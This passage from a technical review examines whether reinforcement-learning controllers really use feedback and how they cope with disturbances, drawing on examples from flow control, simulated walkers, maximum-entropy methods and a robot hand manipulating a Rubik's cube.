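The live policies in the table come from ten training runs per task and the replays from only three, so it is fairer to compare each recording with the live episode it came from. In that comparison, averaged over all of training, the live policy was ahead by about 3% of the stationary cylinder's drag when the task was to increase drag, and had no measurable advantage when the task was to reduce it. But with only three training runs, the margin of error for reducing drag is about 6% either way, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from feedback.

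A recording may work in chaotic water because the reward depends on average drag. The details of the wake differ from run to run, but a strong, regular rotation may impose much the same overall pattern each time. The fixed rhythm, which used only a clock, did about as well as the policy, and this supports the explanation. Clock-driven oscillators can also make simulated robots walk.

Other flow-control tasks have even simpler solutions. In the simulations of *Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control in Experiments* (2020), the controller learned to reduce drag on a cylinder by spinning two control cylinders in opposite directions at close to full speed. *How to Control Hydrodynamic Force on Fluidic Pinball via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a learned controller for three cylinders only matched the best combination of drag and lift from a brute-force search over open-loop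 settings. The best setting in that search spun all three cylinders at full speed in the same direction.

The policies needed information about the flow to learn how to increase drag, but not to carry out the learned commands under the same conditions. When Terpin and D'Andrea withheld the flow estimate during training, the policies still learned to reduce drag by 31.4%, but none of ten runs learned to increase it well, and the average increase was 1.8%. Spinning the cylinder usually lowers drag at first, even in episodes where it later rises. The researchers think this early drop steers training away from policies that would increase drag. Similarly, Go-Explore uses saved game states to find the right actions but doesn't need them to replay those actions under the same conditions.

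Terpin and D'Andrea caution that their replays, all in settled water, do not show that feedback is useless while the policy is running. They also compared how the fluctuations in drag were spread over low and high frequencies, and found a difference between the live run and the replays that does not appear in the averages. When the task was to increase drag, the live run differed from the average replay by 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1, while individual replays differed from that average by 0.022. The gap was larger when the task was to reduce drag. The motor's movements showed no clear difference.

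The cylinder turned in much the same way in the live and replayed runs, but the drag varied differently over time. Perhaps the live policy timed its turns to the swirls present, while the replays met different ones. The experiment can't confirm this, and whatever the live policy was doing had little effect on average drag.

### What a successful replay leaves open

Go-Explore's stored action sequences show that undisturbed Atari games don't require feedback for a high score. The replayed actions and the fixed rhythm show that controlling the cylinder's drag in settled water doesn't require it either. This is true of the tasks whether or not a policy uses its observations.

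The policy may not use its observations. For example, a controller that has learned to spin a cylinder at full speed may give the same command whatever the sensor readings are. It then could not respond to a disturbance, although the disturbance might do no harm if full speed is still the right command.

Alternatively, the policy may use its observations without affecting the score, as the feedback law did in the undisturbed scalar example. This could be true of the cylinder policy, so the replays are not evidence that it would fail if someone disturbed the water.

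Freezing a policy's observations can help show whether it reacts to them. Testing whether those reactions help requires a disturbance.

The standard remedy in Atari is to change the task by using sticky actions, which add randomness throughout the game, so a policy usually has to react to score well. Ecoffet and colleagues describe sticky actions as the community standard and exclude results from their comparisons if they used only the older method, which begins each game with a random number of idle steps. Idle steps create a limited set of starting points, after which the game is as deterministic as before, so the Brute can memorise a good sequence of actions for each one. In Freeway, idle steps have no effect.

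Sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous action, usually reveal whether a policy relies on feedback, but not always, because a repeat makes no difference to a policy that always holds one action. A high score with sticky actions is therefore convincing evidence that a policy uses feedback only if it beats the best fixed sequence of actions under the same conditions. The standard setup also doesn't test recovery from unseen disturbances, since policies normally train with sticky actions too. Training without sticky actions and turning them on only for the test would measure that recovery, but only for this one mild kind of disturbance.

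An equivalent test in the water channel would add a disturbance and compare the live policy with a replay of its recorded actions. Terpin and D'Andrea propose experiments that vary the initial wake, the timing of the actions or the incoming flow.

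## Simulated walkers pushed only at test time

A simulator makes it easy to train a policy without disturbances and then push the body it controls. Rajeswaran and colleagues did this in 2017 with some of the simulated bodies that researchers use to compare learning algorithms. They trained all their policies without pushes, so any ability to withstand one had to come from something other than practice with pushes.

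### Simple policies with high scores

The bodies come from a standard set of tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They include the Swimmer (a chain of links in a fluid), the Hopper (a single leg) and the Walker (a pair of legs that moves only within a vertical plane). The reward is mostly for moving forward.

Rajeswaran et al. used two kinds of policy, both much simpler than the usual neural networks. The first is linear. It computes the motor torques a from the observation s, a list of joint positions, joint speeds and, for some bodies, contacts:

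a = Ws + b + noise.

Apart from the constant b and the noise, this has the same form as the LQR. The second kind first turns the observation into a few hundred wave-like features,

yᵢ = sin(Σⱼ Pᵢⱼsⱼ/ν + φᵢ),

and then applies a linear rule to them, a = Wy + b + noise. The numbers P and φ are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only W, b and the amount of noise.

The scale ν, roughly the average distance between observations, determines how far the effect of training in one state extends to others. Two observations a distance ν apart have features with a correlation of about 0.61, while at a distance of 3ν the correlation is about 0.01. Training in one state therefore changes what a policy with these features does in similar states but has almost no effect in very different ones, whereas a linear policy applies the same gains in every state.

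On the standard tasks, the linear and feature policies both did about as well as neural networks. With the Walker, the linear policy scored 5,234 and the feature policy 5,867, compared with 5,594 for a neural network in earlier work. In *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht reported linear policies that scored 11,389 with the Walker. They also trained a simulated human body from many random seeds, and some of the resulting policies hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. They did not test pushes, but their results show that training on the same reward can produce very different gaits.

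### Narrow starts and varied starts

The standard tasks begin every run in nearly the same posture, and the Hopper's and Walker's runs end when the body falls over. Training on these tasks produced the walkers mentioned earlier, which fell after small perturbations, and a Swimmer that couldn't turn back after its heading changed. Like the lookup policy in the scalar example, these policies used feedback but responded well only near the states they had visited.

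Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore redesigned the tasks. They started some of the Walker's runs with the body lying on the ground, and they started the Swimmer and the four-legged Ant facing in random directions. They then compared three ways of training:

1. Runs start in nearly the same posture and end early if the body falls.
2. Runs start in nearly the same posture and continue after a fall.
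3. Runs start in varied postures or directions and continue after a fall.

The Swimmer has no rule for ending a run early, so its comparison covered only narrow and varied starts. In the test, all bodies began with the same positions and velocities. The Hopper and the Walker received a force along their direction of movement for half a second, and the Swimmer's heading was changed by up to 90 degrees either way. Success was measured by distance travelled.

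Training from varied starting positions gave the best results, and the feature policies resisted the disturbances better than the linear ones. The redesigned training also produced policies that could get up after a fall and carry on, including a Hopper policy that got up and resumed its normal hop. The paper presents the distances only as graphs.

State coverage explains this well. If a run ends when the walker falls, training never collects reward from the ground, so it doesn't shape the policy's actions there. The same happened with the second coordinate in the two-dimensional linear example. Letting runs continue after a fall helps early on, when the policy falls often. But falls become rare as the gait improves, and training then collects little data from the ground. Starting some runs on the ground keeps supplying that data, so the policy has to learn to get up while it learns to walk,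 and can't forget one skill as it improves at the other.

The test pushes were a new kind of disturbance, but many of the resulting states were familiar from training. A Walker that has fallen after a push is in much the same position as one that began the run lying down. The overlap is even closer for the Swimmer, because a rotated Swimmer looks like one that started out facing the wrong way, and the only difference is that the rotation happens during the run.

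Starting states weren't the only thing that changed, however. In the redesigned tasks, the reward for the Hopper and the Walker at each step was

speed − 3(height − desired height)² − 0.1 × effort,

where height is the height of the torso and effort is the sum of the squared actions. A torso one metre too low costs as much as losing three metres per second of speed, so this reward pays directly for getting up. The Swimmer's new reward likewise included a small penalty for facing the wrong way. Rajeswaran et al. also changed masses and motor strengths so that the bodies had less power to spare.

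The comparison between the second and third set-ups is the most useful because, as described, they differ only in their starting states, although the paper doesn't explicitly say that the rewards and physics were identical. If they were, varied starts made policies more robust without any change to the reward. There is weaker evidence that an ordinary speed reward plus varied starts would have been enough.

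### The same brittleness with other algorithms

In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues used three widely used algorithms to train neural-network policies on the Walker, the Hopper, the HalfCheetah and two pendulum tasks. They trained the policies in an undisturbed simulator, then tested them with added noise, wind, or changes in mass, friction and gravity. Performance fell in all these conditions, and no algorithm was consistently the most robust.

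They examined one of the algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in more detail on the Walker. The table shows the average scores of policies trained with and without random noise in their actions, when that noise is present during testing.

| Action noise in the test | Trained without added noise | Trained with noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,679 | 3,597 |
| 0.2 | 2,096 | 3,044 |
| 0.4 | 920 | 1,952 |

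Policies trained with noise of 0.2 scored more than twice as high as the others under noise of 0.4, which was larger than any they had trained with, though their performance still fell by almost half. However, training on Walkers with varied mass, wind, friction and gravity brought no clear gain when these quantities varied in the test.

Zhao and colleagues also compared seven variants of PPO and found that those with higher training scores were generally less robust. The correlation was negative in 18 of 20 combinations of body and disturbance, although some correlations were close to zero and each was based on only seven variants. During one training run with the Walker, robustness improved at first and then declined while the training score kept improving. A researcher who picks the policy with the highest training score may therefore pick one of the less robust ones.

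### Walking by the clock

The oscillators in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* make bodies walk without reading any sensor, so a walker that keeps going after a push may owe little to feedback in its policy. Each joint i follows an oscillator that sets its desired angle:

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the size of the swing, bᵢ is its midpoint and φᵢ sets how far the joint runs ahead of or behind the others. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. All joints share these two speeds.

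The simplest case is the Swimmer, which needs only two sine waves. Both complete 0.62 cycles per second, and one runs 0.95 of a cycle ahead of the other. When the researchers removed this offset by forcing the joints to move in step, the Swimmer's score dropped from 356 to −82.

The oscillators were also trained on reward alone, by a search procedure that tried different settings and kept those with better total scores. They have about a dozen adjustable numbers, while soft actor-critic (SAC) policies have on average 27,000 times as many. The table compares the oscillators with SAC and DDPG, an older algorithm that also trains neural networks. Each score is an average over ten training runs. Every run lasted a million steps, except that the oscillators in the third column had three times as much training.

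| Body | Oscillators | Oscillators, longer training | SAC | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 4,514 | 265 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 10,538 | 11,267 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 4,039 | 1,240 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 240 | 25 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 2,500 | 3,192 | 563 |

SAC was clearly better on every body except the Swimmer. The oscillators did about as well overall as PPO. Some of the oscillators' reward was easy to get, since the standard rewards for the Ant, the Hopper and the Walker include a bonus for every step without a fall. But staying up is the part of the task one would expect to require feedback, and the oscillators kept the one-legged Hopper up without it.

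The researchers then disturbed the trained controllers by adding noise to one sensor, fixing it at zero, or fixing it at a large constant value. The oscillators were unaffected because they do not use the sensor. SAC's performance fell steeply, and the other learned policies also got worse. When the researchers trained SAC with noise on that sensor, it learned to ignore the sensor and became much less sensitive to the fault. The original SAC policies were therefore using feedback, but part of it was a reaction to a sensor they evidently did not need for a good score.

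Random pushes did lower the oscillators' scores. Each step had a 5% chance of a 5-newton push in a random direction, or about 50 pushes per run. The researchers conclude that open-loop control is vulnerable to disturbances and cannot recover from falls, and that feedback becomes essential in those cases.

They also tested both kinds of controller on a real four-legged robot about the size of a cat, with a spring between each motor and the part it moves. They trained the controllers in a simulator that included the springs but not the behaviour of the motors, so the real robot differed from anything in training. SAC's average speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot, because it had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked only in the simulator. The oscillators, which could not observe the robot's body, slowed less, from 0.55 to 0.36. They deliberately trained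 the controllers without domain randomisation or any reward for smooth movement, which are common remedies for walking robots.

### Gaits and joints that absorb a push

A body can shed a disturbance without any learned feedback in at least two ways.

The first is mechanical. If each stride shrinks a small forward lean, the lean dies away without any sensor measuring it, as errors did in the stable scalar system. Whether a lean shrinks or grows depends on the body's shape and springs, the ground and the gait. If falling reduces reward, training can find a gait that makes the lean shrink faster, even for a controller that never reads the state.

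The second is feedback that a designer has built in below the policy, such as the controller that turns the oscillators' desired joint angles into torques:

torque = k₁(desired angle − actual angle) − k₂ × joint speed.

This makes each joint behave like a damped spring, so if a push bends the knee, it straightens again. For the Hopper, k₁ is 10 and k₂ is 0.5, so a motionless joint 0.05 radians (about three degrees) from its target receives half the maximum torque. The researchers treat this controller as part of the environment, since many real robots come with one. They suspect that more oscillators could replace it, because its torques look periodic, but they did not try this.

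However, if the whole body tips forward while every joint keeps its desired angle, the joint-angle controllers measure no error and do not correct the tilt. Recovery then depends on the body's mechanics or on a policy that observes the tilt.

The policies that Rajeswaran and colleagues trained commanded torques directly, so no joint-position controller contributed to the recovery they saw. Mechanics could still have helped the Hopper and the Walker withstand a push. Policies trained from a narrow range of starting states did worse, which shows that the body alone didn't guarantee recovery, but varied starts may have produced mechanically steadier gaits as well as better reactions. Replaying the recorded torques after the same push would help to separate these two explanations.

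The Swimmer is a more convincing case of learned feedback. The fluid around it has no preferred direction, so a Swimmer whose movements followed only a clock would, if rotated by 90 degrees, keep swimming at 90 degrees to its old course. To return to that course, it needs information about its heading. Getting up from the ground is similar, because the right movements depend on how the body has landed, and a walking rhythm is unlikely to produce them by chance.

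### Rewarding random actions

Training with random actions should widen the range of states that a policy visits. When Rajeswaran and colleagues let training adjust the amount of noise in the actions, however, their policies for all six standard tasks scored 1% to 16% higher with the noise turned off. An algorithm that maximises reward will therefore tend to reduce the noise, and with it the range of states visited. This may partly explain why robustness declined late in training in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

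*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* counteracts this by paying the policy for randomness. It maximises the sum over all steps of

r(s, a) + αH,

where r is the ordinary reward and H is the entropy of the policy's choice, a measure of how spread out its actions are. With two possible actions, H is 0.69 if the policy picks each half the time, 0.33 if it picks one of them nine times out of ten, and zero if it always picks the same one. The coefficient α sets the price. A policy can still act precisely where precision matters, by giving up the bonus in those states and collecting it elsewhere. Zhao et al. found that adding an entropy bonus usually made PPO more robust, sometimes by a large margin.

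Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this kind of training gives a guarantee against some changes in the system. To get a guarantee for a positive reward r over runs of T steps, the designer has to train on a more pessimistic reward,

(1/T) log r + the entropy of the next state.

The logarithm gives changes in low rewards more weight, since a fall from 10 to 1 reduces it as much as a fall from 100 to 10. The second term is larger in states where the outcome is already uncertain, and the designer can ignore it if the system is equally noisy everywhere. The policy's entropy-regularised score on the pessimistic reward gives a lower bound on its performance on r in every altered system within a certain set.

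The size of that set depends on a budget, which limits the average change along the policy's path. Within that limit, an adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many. For policies that choose from a finite list of actions, the budget is at least the total entropy of the policy's choices over a run, so a more random policy has a guarantee against larger changes. In a worked example with a linear system, the adversary doubles the variance of the noise and shifts every next state by β. The guarantee applies if β²/2 plus a constant fits within the budget. The tolerated shift therefore grows only with the square root of the budget, and a budget smaller than the constant covers no such shift.

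The need for a pessimistic reward seriously limits the guarantee, because running a maximum-entropy algorithm on an ordinary reward gives a guarantee for a different reward from the one used in training. Eysenbach and Levine also leave open whether the guarantee covers the sets of disturbances that control engineers normally consider.

Their experiments with simulated robot arms are easier to interpret. In one, they trained an arm to push a puck to a goal with nothing in the way, then added an obstacle for the test. A standard algorithm had learned a single route, and the puck almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, some of which happened to miss it. This makes the policy more robust, but doesn't require it to react to the obstacle.

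A second test moved the puck after 20 steps. All the maximum-entropy policies did well when nothing moved, but only the one trained with the largest α could handle the larger displacements. In this test the policy did have to change its actions, and it could probably do so because random pushing in training had already left the puck in many odd places. In a third test, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and an adversary searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both the standard and the maximum-entropy policies succeeded nearly every time after small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded after shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither could handle larger ones.

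SAC is a maximum-entropy algorithm, but its collapse with a faulty sensor and on the real four-legged robot does not contradict the theorem. The theorem covers changes in how the system responds to actions, not false observations. The real robot did respond differently, but SAC had trained on an ordinary reward, and the difference may have been far larger than its randomness could protect against.

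### Keeping several policies in reserve

A single random policy can vary its actions without learning a truly different way to do the task. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) encouraged variety more directly with SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning), which trains several policies at once in a single undisturbed environment. The main experiments used five policies, all sharing one neural network that receives the policy's number as an extra input.

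A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess from the state of the body which policy is in control. The reward at each step is

r + α[log q − log p],

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct policy and p is the probability of guessing it by chance. With five policies, the bracket is zero if the discriminator is only guessing and 1.61 if it is certain. The policies therefore earn more by visiting distinguishable states. They receive this bonus only in runs whose ordinary score is within 10% of the best that SAC achieved, which prevents them from becoming different by becoming bad.

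In the test, each policy runs once in the changed environment, and the one with the highest score is used from then on. The changes were an obstacle, a force on one joint between steps 10 and 15, or a failure of some motors for up to 100 steps, none of which occurred in training. The next table shows how much choosing among five policies raised the score under the force, for a single training run. The third column gives the score of the policy that was best without the force, and the fourth gives the best score among all five. Without the force, the best scores were −72 for the HalfCheetah, 894 for the Walker and 664 for the Hopper.

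| Body | Force | Policy that was best without the force | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 300 | −424 | −223 |
| HalfCheetah | 500 | −670 | −284 |
| HalfCheetah | 900 | −1,283 | −1,238 |
| Walker | 50 | 788 | 788 |
| Walker | 70 | 475 | 514 |
| Walker | 90 | 35 | 122 |
| Hopper | 70 | 376 | 630 |
| Hopper | 90 | 191 | 635 |

The Hopper benefited most from having several policies. The one that scored best without disturbance lost over 70% of its score under the largest force shown, while another lost almost nothing. The HalfCheetah had to reach a point three metres away, and at each of 500 steps it lost points in proportion to the remaining distance. It would lose about 1,500 points by staying at the start, and by that standard none of its policies achieved much under a force of 900. With an obstacle in the HalfCheetah's path, the same policy was best at every height listed,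 so the other four added nothing.

Over three training runs for each body, SMERL was at least as robust as ordinary SAC on all three kinds of change. Some of that advantage comes from trying several policies and keeping the best. Kumar and colleagues controlled for this by training SAC with five policies but no bonus for variety. This version was more robust than a single SAC policy in eight of the nine combinations of body and disturbance. SMERL's remaining advantage over it is better evidence that variety helps. However, they chose SMERL's settings by testing candidates with an obstacle in the HalfCheetah's path, so the method had benefited from that obstacle even though its policies never trained with it.

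SMERL also differs from a walker that regains its balance in mid-stride because it needs five scored attempts under the new conditions, and a real robot might break during the first. Once a run starts, each policy has to deal with the force in its own way, and the experiments do not show whether a policy succeeds through feedback or because its gait happens to be steadier.

According to Kumar and colleagues' theory, this approach should work only when the best policy for the changed environment was already nearly optimal in the original one and follows the same trajectories in both. A blocked path with a slightly longer detour fits these conditions well. A force on a joint fits them only approximately, because the force alters the trajectory. In the Walker experiments, SMERL's score declined as the force grew and the best policy for coping with it became worse at ordinary walking.

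## A robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube

Rajeswaran and colleagues' walkers chose each action from the current observation alone. A policy with memory can also use what happened earlier in the run, for instance to work out that an object is heavier than usual. A well-known example is the policy that OpenAI trained in simulation and used in 2019 to make a human-like robot hand manipulate a real Rubik's cube.

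### What the hand learned and what a program computed

An existing program, the Kociemba solver, calculates which faces to turn and in what order, so the hand did not learn how to solve the puzzle. The policy receives one subgoal at a time, which is either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the whole cube so that a different face is on top. It has to find finger movements that do this without dropping the cube. *Cube Controversy*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that critics accused OpenAI of overstating its claim to have taught the robot to solve the cube.

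The policy acts 12.5 times a second. It observes the positions of the fingertips, the position and orientation of the cube, and how far the cube is from the subgoal, but not the angles of the hand's joints or any velocities. It carries information from one step to the next using an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of neural-network layer, with 1,024 units. The policy received reward for progress towards the subgoal, plus 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 points for dropping the cube.

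The best policies learned partly by copying earlier ones, which had learned by trial and error without human demonstrations. According to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, whenever the researchers redesigned the neural network, they first trained the new version to match the old one's outputs, which saved weeks or months of training. In total, training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

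### Widening the simulator's ranges

With ordinary domain randomisation, designers choose the range of each simulated quantity by hand. The OpenAI researchers introduced *automatic domain randomisation* (ADR), in which every range starts as a single value and widens as the policy improves. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, such as friction, gravity or the size of the cube, and works as follows:

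1. It picks a quantity at random and sets it to one of its two bounds. It draws all the other quantities at random from their current ranges.
2. It runs the policy in this simulation and counts the subgoals achieved.
3. Once it has 240 results for the same bound, it averages them.
4. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the bound outwards by a small step. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the bound inwards. Otherwise the bound stays where it is.
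5. It discards the 240 results and starts collecting again.

About half of all runs test a bound in this way, and the others draw every quantity from within its range. The policy trains on both.

Each step moves a bound on the cube's size by about 0.3%. Both bounds began at 5.7 centimetres, and the range eventually ran from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, or about 50 steps outward at each end. Because the algorithm tests one bound at a time, it doesn't check whether the policy can cope when many quantities are extreme at once.

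The researchers trained one policy with ADR and another with hand-chosen ranges, each for about two weeks, on the simpler task of turning a solid block. In simulations with the hand-chosen ranges, the ADR policy averaged 40.5 goals out of a possible 50 and the other policy averaged 42.5. On the real hand, over ten trials each, the ADR policy averaged 13.3 goals and the other policy averaged 2.7.

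ADR can only vary effects that the simulator includes. To approximate the effects it leaves out, the researchers used small neural networks with random weights to push on each piece of the cube and interfere with the hand's actions. They also tried adversaries trained to make the policy fail, but the random networks produced policies that transferred better to other simulations.

### State feedback and adaptation

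Some disturbances change the state of a system, and others change how it responds to actions. If the cube slips, the next observation shows its new position, and a fixed rule can correct the error immediately, which is called *state feedback*. If the cube becomes more slippery, a single observation may look normal. The policy has to infer the change from how the cube responds to several actions, and then act differently in positions where its old actions used to work. This change of behaviour is called *adaptation*, and it requires some record of the past.

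The scalar system from the first section shows the difference. Suppose its motor suddenly has only a fifth of its former strength:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 0.2u(t).

The fixed law u = −0.7x still reacts to every error, but the state now grows by 6% a step. A controller with a memory could record that applying −0.7 at x = 1 led to 1.06 instead of 0.5, and calculate the motor's strength as (1.06 − 1.2)/(−0.7) = 0.2. It could then raise its gain from 0.7 to 3.5, so that the state halves at each step again. With noise, it would need several steps to estimate the strength reliably.

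The hand's network weights stay fixed while it works, so any adaptation must happen in the LSTM's memory, whereas some walking robots have a separately trained module for adapting. Varied training encourages adaptation. If the size and friction of the cube differ from run to run, a policy that infers them early can achieve more subgoals in the rest of the run. The researchers call this emergent meta-learning because the policy is never rewarded directly for adapting.

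### Wiping the memory, changing the dynamics and breaking a joint

To look for adaptation, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the policy had to flip the cube 50 times. Without any disturbance, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and the time soon fell to about 4 seconds. In further trials they disturbed the system after the 10th flip and again after the 30th, in one of three ways:

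- They wiped the policy's memory, leaving the hand and cube as they were. The next flip took longer, though not as long as the first flip of a trial, and the times then returned to normal. The policy almost never failed.
- They drew new values for all the randomised quantities, leaving the memory intact. Flips again slowed down and then recovered, but failures were more common than after a memory wipe. The new values came from the ranges used in training, so only the timing of the change was new.
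- They stopped a randomly chosen joint from moving. The failure rate jumped and then gradually fell. The variations used in training included changes to the range and stiffness of joints, but no disabled joint.

If the policy stores estimates of its situation, it should slow down temporarily when it has to make them again. Erasing its memory removes the estimates, and changing the dynamics makes them wrong. The flips speed up as the policy handles the cube and gathers new information.

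There are other explanations, however. The policy doesn't observe velocities or joint angles, so its memory may also track these. Wiping the memory would then briefly disrupt ordinary state feedback, even if the memory held no information about friction or the cube's size. A sudden change in the dynamics can also leave the cube in an awkward position, which would slow flips until the hand regained a good grip. State feedback could restore that grip without a new estimate of the dynamics. The researchers themselves use the cube's position to explain why the first flip of a trial is slower than the flip after a memory wipe.

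The falling failure rate after a joint breaks is even weaker evidence, because failed trials drop out of the later averages. Suppose the policy never adapts, and that half of the possible breakages cause a 10% chance of failure per flip and the other half 1%. The average failure rate starts at 5.5%. After 20 flips, most of the trials with a serious breakage have ended, and the average rate across all remaining trials is about 2.2%. The researchers avoid this problem in their timings by including only trials that reached 50 flips, but they don't correct the failure rates for it.

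The best evidence for adaptation comes from trials in which a joint was broken from the start. Flips in these trials kept getting faster over the whole run of 50, which lasts more than three minutes, far longer than a policy should need to estimate a few velocities or regain its grip. When the joint broke partway through, flips never became quite as fast, perhaps because the memory still held information from before the break, or because the policy had had less time to learn about the fault. Flips with a joint broken from the start never became as fast as those with a healthy hand.

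The researchers also trained a small separate network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of a run its predictions were little better than chance, but within five seconds over 80% of them were correct. For the cube's mass, accuracy only reached 50% to 60%. So the memory contains information about the cube's size, but this doesn't prove that the policy uses it. One way to test that would be to copy the memory from a run with a large cube into a run with a small one and see whether the fingers open too wide.

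### Gloves, straps and a toy giraffe

The researchers tested several disturbances on the real hand while the policy manipulated the cube. The simulator included none of the objects they used, but training had included variations with similar effects.

| Test on the real hand | What it changed | Similar variation in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber glove | Friction and shape of the fingers | Varied friction, small changes to the hand's geometry |
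| Straps tying fingers together | Fingers could not move independently | Varied joint limits, random interference with actions |
| Blanket over hand and cube | The cameras' view | Noise in the policy's observations, varied lighting and colours for the vision network |
| Pen and toy giraffe poking the cube | Forces from outside | Random forces on every piece of the cube |

The tied fingers are the most convincing example of a new kind of disturbance, since nothing in training linked one finger to another. The pokes are the least convincing, because the policy was trained with random forces on the cube throughout.

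The researchers showed these tests on video but did not measure the hand's performance in them. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the hand could perform most flips and face rotations under every disturbance, though not at its best. Without counts, we can't tell how much worse it did with tied fingers than with free ones, or whether it adapted or was simply good enough to succeed without adapting.

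The hand also recovered from some of its own mistakes. When it turned the wrong face, it could usually turn it back and continue with the original subgoal. When a face was stuck, it often changed its grip and tried again. But after being stuck for a while, it seemed more likely to drop the cube on the next flip. The researchers suggest, though they did not measure this, that after several seconds with a nearly motionless cube, its memory no longer held the information it needed for flipping.

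### Success rates on the real cube

The researchers measured how often the undisturbed hand could solve the cube. Every trial used the same scramble, which takes 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. To save labour, they gave the hand a solved cube and had it perform the scramble, which is as hard as undoing it. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one subgoal. Each row of the table covers ten trials.

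| Policy | Average subgoals achieved | Half of the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months of training | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy, cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first three rows, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. In the last row, the hand relied on cameras for the angles too, and it never completed the scramble. The 20% applies to the hardest scrambles, which need 26 quarter turns, the most any position requires. The 60% applies to scrambles that need about 15.

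The best policy failed in eight of 276 attempts at a subgoal, or about 3%. At that rate, the chance of completing 43 subgoals in a row is only about 28%. The hand could recover from many errors and still fail most full scrambles, because one drop ends a trial. It was also more likely to fail in the first few moves, which the researchers think is because it had had little time to learn how the real cube behaved.

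### Later work on faults and knocks

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of joint faults in more detail in *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*. They trained a simulated 16-joint hand to rotate a cube, using automatic domain randomisation but no joint faults. They then introduced faults in the commands to one joint during the run, such as a delay, a constant offset or a restricted range. A run succeeded if the hand kept the cube turning at 5 degrees a second or more for ten seconds without dropping it. The success rate fell from 97.5% to 87.7%. In almost all the additional failures, the hand kept hold of the cube but turned it too slowly.

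Some faults lowered success much more than the average. A constant offset in an index-finger joint lowered it by 51.8 percentage points, and a restricted range of motion in that finger lowered it by 37.0. Training a second policy on such faults to correct the first policy's actions raised average success under faults to 91.3%. Using a network without memory as the second policy lowered that average by only 0.8 points. However, the first policy still had its memory, and the memoryless network had access to the gap between commanded and actual joint positions, which may reveal a fault almost immediately.

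Deng and colleagues also tested a real hand, measuring how fast it turned the cube but not how often it succeeded. Under the policy trained without faults, the cube slowed from 20.1 to 16.7 degrees a second during a ten-second fault and returned to 20.3 afterwards. The fault had ended by then, so the policy didn't need to adapt for the cube to return to normal speed.

Memory made a much larger difference in *DexFormer 2.0* (2026), which trained one policy to grasp objects with 18 robot arm-hand combinations. Removing the policy's short memory lowered success from 89.0% to 79.1% on those combinations and from 51.2% to 24.5% on six new ones. This is evidence that memory helps a policy adjust to an unfamiliar body, but the experiment that removed memory did not include faults.

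With its memory, the policy tolerated joint faults fairly well, though it had never trained on them. Success fell from 89.0% to 81.7% when one hand joint's target was fixed at zero from the start, and to 86.4% when a joint was set to hold its position after one second. A simpler policy with a different kind of memory fell from 64.8% to 59.5% under the first fault. Both lost about 8% of their original success rate, so the more successful policy was not proportionally more robust. Training on the faults reduced the loss from 7.3 to 5.1 points, but success on the six new combinations without faults fell to 34.8%. The researchers therefore left faults out of the final policy's training.

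State coverage matters for hands as it did for walkers. In *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026), a policy trained from many different starting grips could rebuild contact with an object, lift it off the palm and move it to its target. A policy trained from a narrow range of grips stalled while regrasping the object. Training with outside forces also helps. *In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools with Dexterous Robot Hands with Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) applied randomly drifting forces to the hand and tool during training, and the resulting policies held the tool more securely when disturbed.

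Another approach is to add a safeguard after a policy has been trained. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a second network that corrects the policy's actions when needed to keep the object from falling. In tests on a real robot hand, it cut drops by 75%.

A robot hand can still fail when a sudden impact exceeds those in its training. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) describes a controller that fails when a tool strikes something hard, such as when a hammer hits a nail. The impact shifts the tool in the hand by a large amount almost instantly, and the training simulator had no such impacts. The same controller can also stall while regrasping an object because, without a sense of touch, it cannot distinguish a finger pressing on the object from one sliding past it.

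## Legged robots outside the conditions they trained on

Legged robots, like robot hands, usually learn in a simulator whose physics varies from run to run. Researchers can then test the trained robot by pushing it, loading it with extra weight or putting it on a slippery floor. A recovery shows more than practice only if training did not include that kind of disturbance.

### A push at the shin

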